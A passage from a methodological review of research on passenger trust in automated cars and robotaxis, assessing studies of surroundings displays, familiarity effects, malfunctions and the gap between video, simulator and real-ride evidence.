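All three increases were significant. Perceived safety rose by more points than trust, but its scale spans six points and the trust scale four, so the gains are nearly equal as shares of their scales. In standard deviations, the gain in trust was medium-sized and the gain in perceived safety somewhat smaller. About 70 percent of the gain in trust had occurred by day 2, when it reached 3.78. Trust may have been levelling off, but three days are too few to tell.

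Trust rose in this study, but self-rated awareness (*p* = 0.90) and mental workload (*p* = 0.96) did not change significantly. In the 2021 study with footage from Ulm, an overlay raised self-rated awareness but not trust. Neither result fits the idea that passengers trust the car more because they feel better informed about the scene.

Trust was also slightly higher in the evenings (3.73) than in the mornings (3.69). Each evening ride followed that day's morning ride, so the difference could reflect the time of day, the experience of one more ride, or both. If trust had grown evenly from ride to ride, the evening average would have been about 0.12 points higher, not 0.04. One participant complained that the software had mistaken many lights for signs, so poorer recognition after dark may have lowered the evening ratings.

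Of the 25 participants who wrote comments, half the total, 10 criticised mistakes in the overlay. It marked a statue as a person, missed people at a bus stop and kept changing its prediction for the same pedestrian. Nine found the colours and flicker excessive, and one of them reported headaches. Six described how their feelings changed with experience. Some of these six said they felt safer or more familiar with the symbols, but new errors renewed their doubts.

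Commenting was voluntary, so the passengers who commented may have been more annoyed or more interested than the rest. Their complaints can be accurate even though average trust rose, because a passenger can dislike the flicker and still become more confident in the car.

### The missing comparison group

Jansen and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure to the overlay increased trust, but they had no group without it.

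An invented example shows what a comparison group would add. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to watch the same videos with or without the overlay. Average trust in the overlay group rises from 3.4 on day 1 to 3.9 on day 3. The meaning of that rise depends on the other group:

| What the overlay does | No overlay, day 1 | No overlay, day 3 | Overlay's advantage, day 1 | Overlay's advantage, day 3 |
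|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps from the start and keeps helping | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Helps only at first | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Helps only with experience | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never helps | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |

The overlay group gains half a point in every row. To find out whether the information still helps on day 3, researchers must compare the groups on that day. Comparing the day 3 difference with the day 1 difference shows whether the benefit has lasted, faded or grown.

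Such a study would need more people. If half of the rise that Jansen and colleagues observed came from the overlay, about 80 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting its effect. This assumes that individual changes in trust vary about as much as they appear to in the published results.

To check whether answering the questionnaire repeatedly raised trust scores, the researchers could ask some people in each group to answer it only after the first and last rides. If their scores rose as much as everyone else's, repeated answering would be an unlikely cause.

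Another problem is that everyone saw the same videos in the same order. The streets may have been calmer in the day 3 videos, or the overlay may have flickered less. Adding a group without the overlay would show the effect of calmer streets but not of a steadier overlay. Varying the order between participants would deal with both.

### Clues in the other ratings

The study cannot show why trust rose, but its results count against two explanations. If participants had drifted into giving more favourable answers to everything, they should also have rated the overlay as more useful and pleasant, but those ratings did not change significantly. The results also count against the idea that trust rose because people learned to read the overlay, since their answers about its complexity and their mental workload were stable when at least one should have fallen.

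Predictability rose, and the overlay may have helped, but participants were also learning the route. By the third morning, they had seen it twice in each direction and knew where to expect crossings.

The simplest explanation is therefore that participants got used to the ride. By the end, they had watched 48 minutes of driving in which nothing went wrong. They may also have noticed that the overlay's mistakes never led to an accident, and worried less about each new mistake.

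That would be a poor reason to trust a real car with the same software. Jansen and colleagues added the overlay to finished videos, so its mistakes could not affect the driving as they might in a real car. The study also did not compare trust with the car's reliability, so its results do not support their suggestion that repeated exposure brings expectations closer to what such cars can do.

### Trust also grows without more information

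Other studies found similar gains without an overlay. In two simulator experiments from 2019, researchers at Ulm University repeatedly measured the trust of drivers using level 3 automation during a single motorway drive. A simple screen in the centre console showed whether the automation was available or switched on, but did not show other road users. Among 15 people whose car never malfunctioned, trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 out of 7 over seven automated overtaking manoeuvres.

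*Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use*, by Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold, reports a study of 55 people who rode in a real driverless four-seat shuttle on a disused airfield, with a safety steward on board. Each person took four rides in one visit. The researchers varied the speed and whether passengers faced forwards or backwards, but did not test a display.

Trust rose from 6.79 out of 10 before the rides to 7.84 afterwards. It rose more among people who drove a car every day (from 6.59 to 8.30) than among the others (from 7.00 to 7.39). But trust did not differ significantly from one ride to the next, averaging 8.19, 8.46, 8.51 and 8.47 after the four rides. The ratings given before and after the full set of rides concerned the vehicle's ability to respond to events, which may explain why they were lower than the ratings after individual rides.

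| | What participants saw | Period | Gain in trust, share of the scale | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Overlay on every ride | Day 1 to day 3 | 12% | 0.50 |
| Ulm simulator, no malfunction | Status of the automation | One drive | 14% | 0.69 |
| Paddeu and colleagues | No display under test | Before to after four rides | 11% | 0.57 |

These gains are not strictly comparable, because the questionnaires differed and only the shuttle study's baseline was people's expectations before any ride. Still, trust can rise without an overlay by about as much as it did in the three-day study. Familiarity alone could explain the rise in that study, although the overlay may have contributed.

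Even one trip can raise trust substantially. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), drivers used a commercially available automated car in real traffic for the first time, and their average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12. Some of a passenger's early doubts may come from unfamiliarity with such cars. If she sees a display on her first ride, researchers could credit the display with reassurance that came from the ride itself.

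Trust probably cannot keep rising at this pace. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) cites earlier research in which drivers' trust in adaptive cruise control tended to settle after about five trips. If trust in robotaxis settled as quickly, a study of six rides might capture most of the initial change but miss what happens once riding becomes routine.

The view ahead, a basic form of information about the surroundings, did affect trust in the shuttle study. At 16 kilometres per hour, trust averaged 8.34 among passengers facing forwards and 6.72 among those facing backwards. At 8 kilometres per hour, the averages were 8.74 and 8.60. Facing backwards also feels different physically, so the view may not explain the whole gap.

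### When something goes wrong

A failure may undo trust built over several uneventful rides, though the loss can be brief. In the first Ulm experiment, another 16 people experienced a malfunction halfway through the drive. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but was back at 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the main part of the drive, it did not differ significantly from that of people who had no malfunction.

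In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether information given in advance could prevent the fall. They told some participants that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. These participants also experienced a malfunction and an emergency stop during practice. Others learned only that the car would switch to a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

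| | Before the malfunction | Just after it | One manoeuvre later | End of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little information (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Explanation and practice (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

The temporary fall was significant only in the group with little information, and the researchers concluded that transparency can prevent it. However, a significant fall in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that the groups differed. A calculation from the published averages and tests gives a *p* value of about 0.14 for the difference between the two falls. The explanation may have helped, but the groups were too small to show this convincingly.

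It is also unclear whether the words or the practice made the difference. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* provides some evidence that practice matters. In that experiment, people who had interactive or virtual-reality training reported more trust after the first failure than people who had watched a video or had no training.

The benefit in the Ulm experiment was brief, whatever caused it. Measuring trust only at the end of the drive would have shown no advantage from the explanation, because the other group's trust had recovered by then. A few minutes of reassurance after an unexpected stop might still be worthwhile for a robotaxi passenger, especially one who would otherwise get out and not ride again.

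### A week at level 3

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues followed 49 drivers over five consecutive days. Each day the drivers made a half-hour commute in a simulator, including about 20 minutes of level 3 automation on a main road. They could use their phones, read or even sleep, but had to be ready to take over.

The drivers' trust was high from the start, at 5.4 out of 7 on Monday, and generally rose during the week. On Thursday, thick fog disabled the sensors, and the car gave drivers only ten seconds' notice to take control instead of the minute they got on other days. Trust did not fall that day or the next. The drivers may have excused the car because of the fog, or concluded that it handled its limits well because it had warned them.

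In their discussion, Large and colleagues write that trust was significantly higher at the end of the week than at the start. Their day-by-day comparisons support a narrower claim. They report significant differences between Tuesday and each of the last three days, but none between Monday and any other day.

Jansen and colleagues cite Large for a different result, that trust stayed stable over five days. They are citing an earlier experiment, reported by Large, Burnett and colleagues (2017) in *A longitudinal simulator study to explore drivers’ behaviour during highly-automated driving*. It had only six drivers, so even a substantial rise in trust could go undetected.

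The 49 drivers also spent less time looking at the road, down from about a third of the automated drive on Monday to less than a fifth by Friday. Yet their self-rated understanding of the situation, measured with the SART, increased over the same period, apart from a dip after Thursday's emergency. Large and colleagues suggest that the drivers had become familiar with the automated car and were not necessarily more aware of the traffic.

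Passengers may likewise stop looking at a display once they are used to the car, and it could then lose its effect even if it is as informative as before. Jansen and colleagues could not observe this, because their website kept each video on full screen and participants had little else to do. The display might matter again when the car brakes hard and the passenger wants to know why.

The five-day experiment also included a comparison close to the one missing from the three-day study. Some drivers had a screen that showed the condition of the car's sensors in green, amber or red, while others saw only whether the car was driving itself. The group sizes in the RAC Foundation's *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?*, a longer account of the experiment, add up to 27 drivers with the sensor display and 22 without it.

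Large and colleagues report that drivers with this display were ready to take over 2.1 seconds sooner in the emergency, but their analysis of trust combines all 49 drivers. Daily averages for each group would show whether trust developed differently between the two, although groups this small could reliably reveal only a large difference. The sensor display also gave no information about pedestrians or other vehicles, so even a clear result would apply only indirectly to displays of the surroundings.

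### People who ride robotaxis

Surveys of robotaxi riders cover real trips, but most compare different people instead of following the same ones. *Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 811 San Francisco Bay Area residents once. Of the 376 who had ridden in a robotaxi, 82 percent trusted automated vehicles to be safe, compared with between 43 and 45 percent of the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who had not ridden in one.

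According to InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis*, a 2024 survey by the market research company J.D. Power found that 76 percent of riders were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 20 percent of the general population. Riding may have increased trust, but people who already trusted the cars were also more likely to try one. Few Americans had ridden in a driverless car as of February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

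The answers about specific worries are more informative. Guirado and colleagues found that 45 percent of passengers were concerned about system malfunctions, compared with 63 percent of pedestrians and cyclists. Roughly 55 percent of each group were concerned about unpredictable human behaviour. This could be because riding taught people about the car but not about other road users, or because people who feared malfunctions chose not to ride.

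Attitudes can also change among people who have never ridden. This Life Mag's *Waymo Closes in on Uber and Lyft Prices* (2026) describes a survey by Obi in areas with robotaxi services, in which 63 percent of adults were at least somewhat comfortable with self-driving cars, up from 35 percent in the previous survey. The respondents had not necessarily ridden in one, and news coverage or seeing the cars on the street could have contributed to the increase.

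Even a survey that recorded how often people rode could make trust appear to grow with repeated rides, because dissatisfied riders stop riding. Suppose that after a first trip, 60 people rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and 40 rate it at 2, for an average of 3.2. If only the first 60 ride again and their ratings stay the same, the average among repeat riders is 4.0.

An operator could avoid this by surveying a random sample of new riders after their first trip and again some weeks later, including those who had stopped riding. To learn whether the display contributed, it could randomly assign some of them a screen showing only the route and arrival time. If their trust caught up with that of riders whose screen showed the surrounding traffic, the fuller display would have helped only at first.

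## Whether findings from videos and simulators hold in real rides

Researchers have mostly tested displays of a vehicle's surroundings on people watching videos at home rather than on passengers in real rides. These viewers feel no braking, face no risk, and often watch the display closely because the researchers asked them to. Some of these differences could make a display seem more helpful than it would be in a real ride, and others could make it seem less helpful.

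### What a viewer at home misses

A passenger in a real car feels a hard stop before knowing the reason for it. Someone watching a video at home doesn't feel the stop and needs less reassurance, so video studies may understate how much an explanation helps. They also miss the motion sickness that looking at a screen in a moving car can cause.

People watching a video are in no danger, which probably raises their perceived safety with every version of a display and leaves less room for improvement. Mistakes in the display also cannot harm them. A viewer may be amused when the software labels a statue as a person, while a passenger may wonder whether the car is about to brake for it. A video could therefore understate both the harm of errors and the benefit of correct information. Because viewers are not vulnerable, their trust ratings are also closer to opinions about the car than to trust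 in the full sense.

Close attention has the opposite effect because it increases both the benefit of the information and the harm of the flicker. Videos also usually show only the view ahead, so a display may tell viewers things that a real passenger could see through the side window.

### The same scenes on a monitor and in a car

Colley and colleagues defend their 2023 video study by citing Vanessa Stange and others (2022), who tested passengers at a junction using a monitor, a simulator and a real vehicle. They say most, but not all, of the effects also appeared on the monitor. *AFiM* (Friedrich, Mayerhofer and colleagues, 2021), a German project report that Stange co-wrote, describes a car experiment and compares it with earlier online and simulator studies.

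Ten people rode in an automated car on a disused airfield while wearing virtual-reality headsets, so they felt the car's real motion but saw a virtual street. In one scene, the car passed a parked vehicle that hid a pedestrian, either staying in the middle of its lane or moving about half a metre to one side. Moving aside had significantly affected ratings of risk and comfort in the simulator, but it had no significant effect in the car. Oncoming traffic did have a significant effect in the car, where trust averaged 3.90 out of 5 with oncoming traffic and 4.17 without it.

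Real passengers may still care about the car's position in its lane. The test car drifted by up to 10 centimetres, which may have masked the shift in lane position, whereas the simulated car stayed exactly in the middle. With only ten participants, the experiment also had just a 30% chance, approximately, of detecting a medium-sized difference between two versions.

In the other scene, the car approached a junction that a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing, and participants pressed a button to start the braking. As in the online study, they preferred early braking. At 50 kilometres per hour, they ideally wanted it to start 66 metres before the stop line, and no later than 42 metres before it. Friedrich and colleagues report that passengers in the car wanted braking to start earlier than participants in the previous research had. The online study therefore predicted the preference for early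 braking, but not how early passengers would want it. Similarly, a video study of displays could correctly show which of two designs is better but give a wrong estimate of how safe passengers would feel with either.

Effects were generally larger in the simulator than in the car. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the headset's low resolution, the closed site and the safety driver may have made the car rides feel less risky. They did not test a display, so their results cannot establish whether a display's effect carries over to real rides. Passengers have to look at a display to get its information, whereas they feel the braking whatever they are doing.

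### Displays in moving vehicles

The best evidence that motion matters for displays comes from *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024), which used a car that drove itself on a campus near Madrid. The car approached a crosswalk and stopped for a pedestrian, gently on some runs and aggressively on others. The passenger sat in the front seat and had a 16-inch screen with sound, and a backup driver was ready to take over.

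In the questionnaires, passengers reported more confidence with the screen only when the car braked aggressively. With gentle braking, passengers can feel early on that the car is stopping, so the screen adds little. This fits Hartwich's simulator study, in which displays mainly reduced discomfort at difficult moments. The result also suggests that a video study could miss the benefit, because viewers can see a hard stop but not feel it.

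A screen can also do worse in a car than its designers expect. Basantis (2019), in *Assessing Alternate Approaches for Conveying Automated Vehicle “Intentions”*, tested sounds and screens on 37 people aged 25 to 38 at Virginia Tech's test track. They rode in the back of a converted Cadillac that steered, braked and accelerated by itself along preset paths at 24 to 56 kilometres per hour, with nobody in the driver's seat. The car could not detect anything, so the researchers scripted the displays to match staged events, such as an inflatable pedestrian crossing the road. A safety driver with a hidden brake sat in the front passenger seat and posed as another participant.

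Each participant rode with only the screen, only the sounds, both or neither. The screen showed the planned path, pedestrians and work zones, while the sounds signalled that the car was starting, was slowing down or had detected a hazard. Comfort, trust and perceived safety were significantly higher with the sounds alone than with the screen alone, the reverse of what Basantis had expected. Ratings with the screen alone were even lower than without any display. Basantis does not report a significant advantage for the sounds over riding without a display.

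The car did not follow the lane markings exactly, and passengers with a screen could compare the displayed path with the car's actual position. Passengers who heard only sounds could keep watching the road. As with the flickering overlay in Ulm, the display may have made the technology's weaknesses easier to see. If so, the lower trust was at least partly justified.

Other ratings suggest that participants simply liked the sounds, which they rated best at conveying the planned path even though no sound represented it. The groups were also small, with eight people hearing only the sounds and eight seeing only the screen. If each person contributes one data point, a difference between groups of eight must exceed one standard deviation to be significant, so a significant result will probably overstate the true effect.

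The briefing before the ride may have mattered too. The first seven people who rode without a display were told that the car would not follow the lane lines precisely, that its steering wheel made a noise and that the track was closed to traffic. They reported significantly more comfort, trust and perceived safety than eight later participants who were not told this. Basantis changed the briefing partway through the study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

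On the final ride, the car drove into the inflatable pedestrian at about 16 kilometres per hour, and the displays did not show the pedestrian. Trust fell sharply afterwards. Participants had a stop button within reach, but only one pressed it. The others may have relied on the car too much, thought the button was only for dangers to themselves, or seen no need to protect an inflatable figure. Researchers cannot assume that passengers will act when a display leaves out something they can see.

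### Rides in low-speed pods

Two experiments in Coventry, England, used an automated pod without a steering wheel or pedals in an indoor arena. *Evaluating How Interfaces Influence the User Interaction with Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Oliveira, Luton and colleagues, 2018) describes the first, in which 20 employees of a car manufacturer each took three five-minute journeys. They followed the journeys on a phone, on a phone and an overhead screen, or on a fitted tablet and an overhead screen. Trust was high with all three setups, above 60 on a scale from 12 to 84, and did not differ significantly between them (*p* = 0.68). The screens mainly showed a map and the arrival time, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of information on the surroundings.

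The second experiment did include such information. In *The influence of system transparency on trust*, Oliveira, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested four displays with 25 people, ranging from a simple journey tracker to a windscreen overlay that marked hazards and the pod's path. Trust was significantly higher with the overlay and with an animated view of the surroundings than before the rides. Part of that increase could come from riding in the pod, whatever the display.

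Some participants questioned whether they would want to see this information all the time, and some felt sick when the display was more engaging. The Virginia Tech experiment excluded people prone to motion sickness, so it could have missed this sickness.

DLR's 2025 shuttle research examined moments when a shuttle stops and waits for help from a remote operator. Passengers trusted the vehicle more when they learned what it perceived and why it acted as it did. This research does not add evidence from real rides, and DLR says that researchers still need to check the results in simulators or real environments.

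### Hidden drivers and imperfect prototypes

Software steered all the moving vehicles in these experiments, whereas in Wizard of Oz studies a hidden person drives. Deng and He review several such studies, including one by Meurer and colleagues in which ten people took 33 rides. The nine participants in another, by Lim and colleagues, wanted a screen with essential information about the trip and the car's status, and an easy way out in an emergency.

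Such studies can show what passengers ask for. They are less suitable for measuring trust, because a human driver may anticipate other people's movements better than the software would, and passengers who trust the car may be responding to the driver's skill.

Prototypes can have the opposite problem, driving worse than a commercial robotaxi probably would. The Virginia Tech car's steering sometimes failed completely and its speed sometimes surged, so safety drivers had to intervene. Researchers can partly avoid both problems by comparing displays in the same vehicle, but only if the display's effect does not depend on how the vehicle drives. The effect did depend on driving in the Madrid experiment, where the screen helped only when the car braked hard.

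### What robotaxi riders report

Robotaxi riders have experienced real driving and real risk. The 18 riders Deng and He interviewed had first tried the service mostly because it was cheap, acquaintances recommended it or they were curious. They disagreed sharply about safety. Some were anxious about having less control and doubted whether the designers knew enough about real driving. Others felt safer than with a human driver because the car was cautious, obeyed the law and could not get into an argument with them.

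Those last riders felt safer partly for a reason that a picture of the street cannot show. Trust also depended on factors outside the ride, including government regulation and what other people said about the service. A display experiment must hold these influences constant to isolate the display's effect, so it does not show how much the display matters compared with them.

Deng and He divide the journey into hailing, pick-up, travelling and drop-off. Riders complained about fixed stopping places, which affect pick-up and drop-off, and about overcautious driving during the trip. They also did not know what to do in an emergency. They wanted to know more about timing and costs as well as how the car operates, so a display of detected pedestrians would meet only part of the demand.

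The conditions of a trip may also change what passengers need. Deng and He summarise research by Liu and colleagues in which users at night relied more on control over the ride and on the brand's reputation, while daytime users prioritised comfort. Most display videos show streets in daylight.

Studies of real riders leave out people who choose not to ride. Deng and He interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had all taken a robotaxi within the previous six months. This excluded anyone too frightened to try one and anyone who had given up on the service more than six months earlier. Deng and He recruited the riders through social media and through other participants, who may know people with similar views. The riders' experience ranged from a single trip to more than 100. By about the fifteenth interview, Deng and He heard little new, but people who avoid robotaxis might have raised other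 concerns.

### One finding among many tests

Many display studies test a large number of outcomes, which is one of the statistical problems that moving an experiment into a real car would not solve. In their 2023 study with a real path planner, Colley and colleagues analysed 16 outcomes, including trust, workload and several ratings of the car's abilities. They tested whether showing the car's own path, other vehicles' paths or the combination affected each one, which makes 48 tests. If the displays had no effect, two or three of these tests would be expected to reach significance by chance.

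Eight did, so at least some of the effects are probably real. A simple comparison of the published averages helps to show which ones are most secure:

| Effect of showing | Average with it | Average without it | Published *p* | *p* from averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's own path, on trust | 3.71 | 3.41 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Car's own path, on SART understanding | 14.57 | 13.76 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
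| Car's own path, on clarity of next action | 5.10 | 4.90 | 0.019 | 0.31 |
| Others' paths, on rating of steering | 5.93 | 5.51 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Others' paths, on rating of speed control | 5.67 | 5.24 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Others' paths, on rating of judgement | 2.30 | 2.44 | 0.004 | 0.48 |

The published tests compare ranks, which can reveal differences that averages hide, so the last column is not necessarily the correct one. The effects on trust, steering and speed control appear with either test. Those on clarity and judgement depend on the choice of test, so they are less certain.

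An overall test can show a difference among several versions even when no two of them differ significantly, as with perceived safety in the study of spoken information. Such a result gives a designer very little help in choosing a version.

Small effects are also hard to confirm in vehicles. Showing the path raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations in the 2023 study. Reliably detecting an effect of that size with separate groups would take about 320 people, far more than took part in any of these test-vehicle experiments. A study with 10 or 20 passengers that finds no significant difference therefore does not contradict a large video study.

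### Who takes part and who runs the studies

Colley and colleagues acknowledge that their online participants were mostly young. They also excluded about a third of the 362 people they recruited for the 2023 study because they failed attention checks. Excluding them was sensible, but the remaining viewers were probably more attentive than ordinary passengers.

The test-vehicle studies do not fill the gap. The ten people on the German airfield averaged 27 years old and all worked at the university that ran the study, because the insurance required it. Nine were men, and the group was very keen on technology. Basantis recruited people aged 25 to 40 because they are the most likely to use ride services. Passengers in their seventies, who may have more to gain from a self-driving car, are rare in both kinds of research.

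Much of the evidence on overlays also comes from one research group. Mark Colley is an author of the 2021, 2022 and 2023 studies with real footage and of the three-day study, and three of those four used streets in Ulm. Their similar methods make the results easier to compare. But if the streets, colours or recruitment methods influenced people's answers, they could have affected several studies in the same way, and the agreement between those studies would be weaker evidence than it appears.

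### What preregistration and replication would add

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect data, including the main outcome, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the statistical test. In the 2023 study, a comparison of all four groups found no significant difference in trust (*p* = 0.09), but a test of the planned path alone did find one. Either analysis is defensible. A preregistered plan would have established which one counted, although it would not have made the video more realistic.

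An independent team could replicate the 2023 study with new participants and trust as the only main outcome, then test the same display with video filmed in a different town. If showing the planned path raised trust in both studies, the original result would be unlikely to be due to chance or to the particular street filmed.

To test whether a display has the same effect in a car as on video, researchers could record automated rides with and without the display, then have one group watch the recordings at home and another take the same rides in the car. If the display raised trust by half a standard deviation at home and not at all in the car, about 64 people in each setting would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the effect in the car were half as large as at home, the researchers would need about 250 people in each setting. Both figures assume that each person experiences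 rides with and without the display, and that individual changes in trust vary about as much as the ratings themselves.
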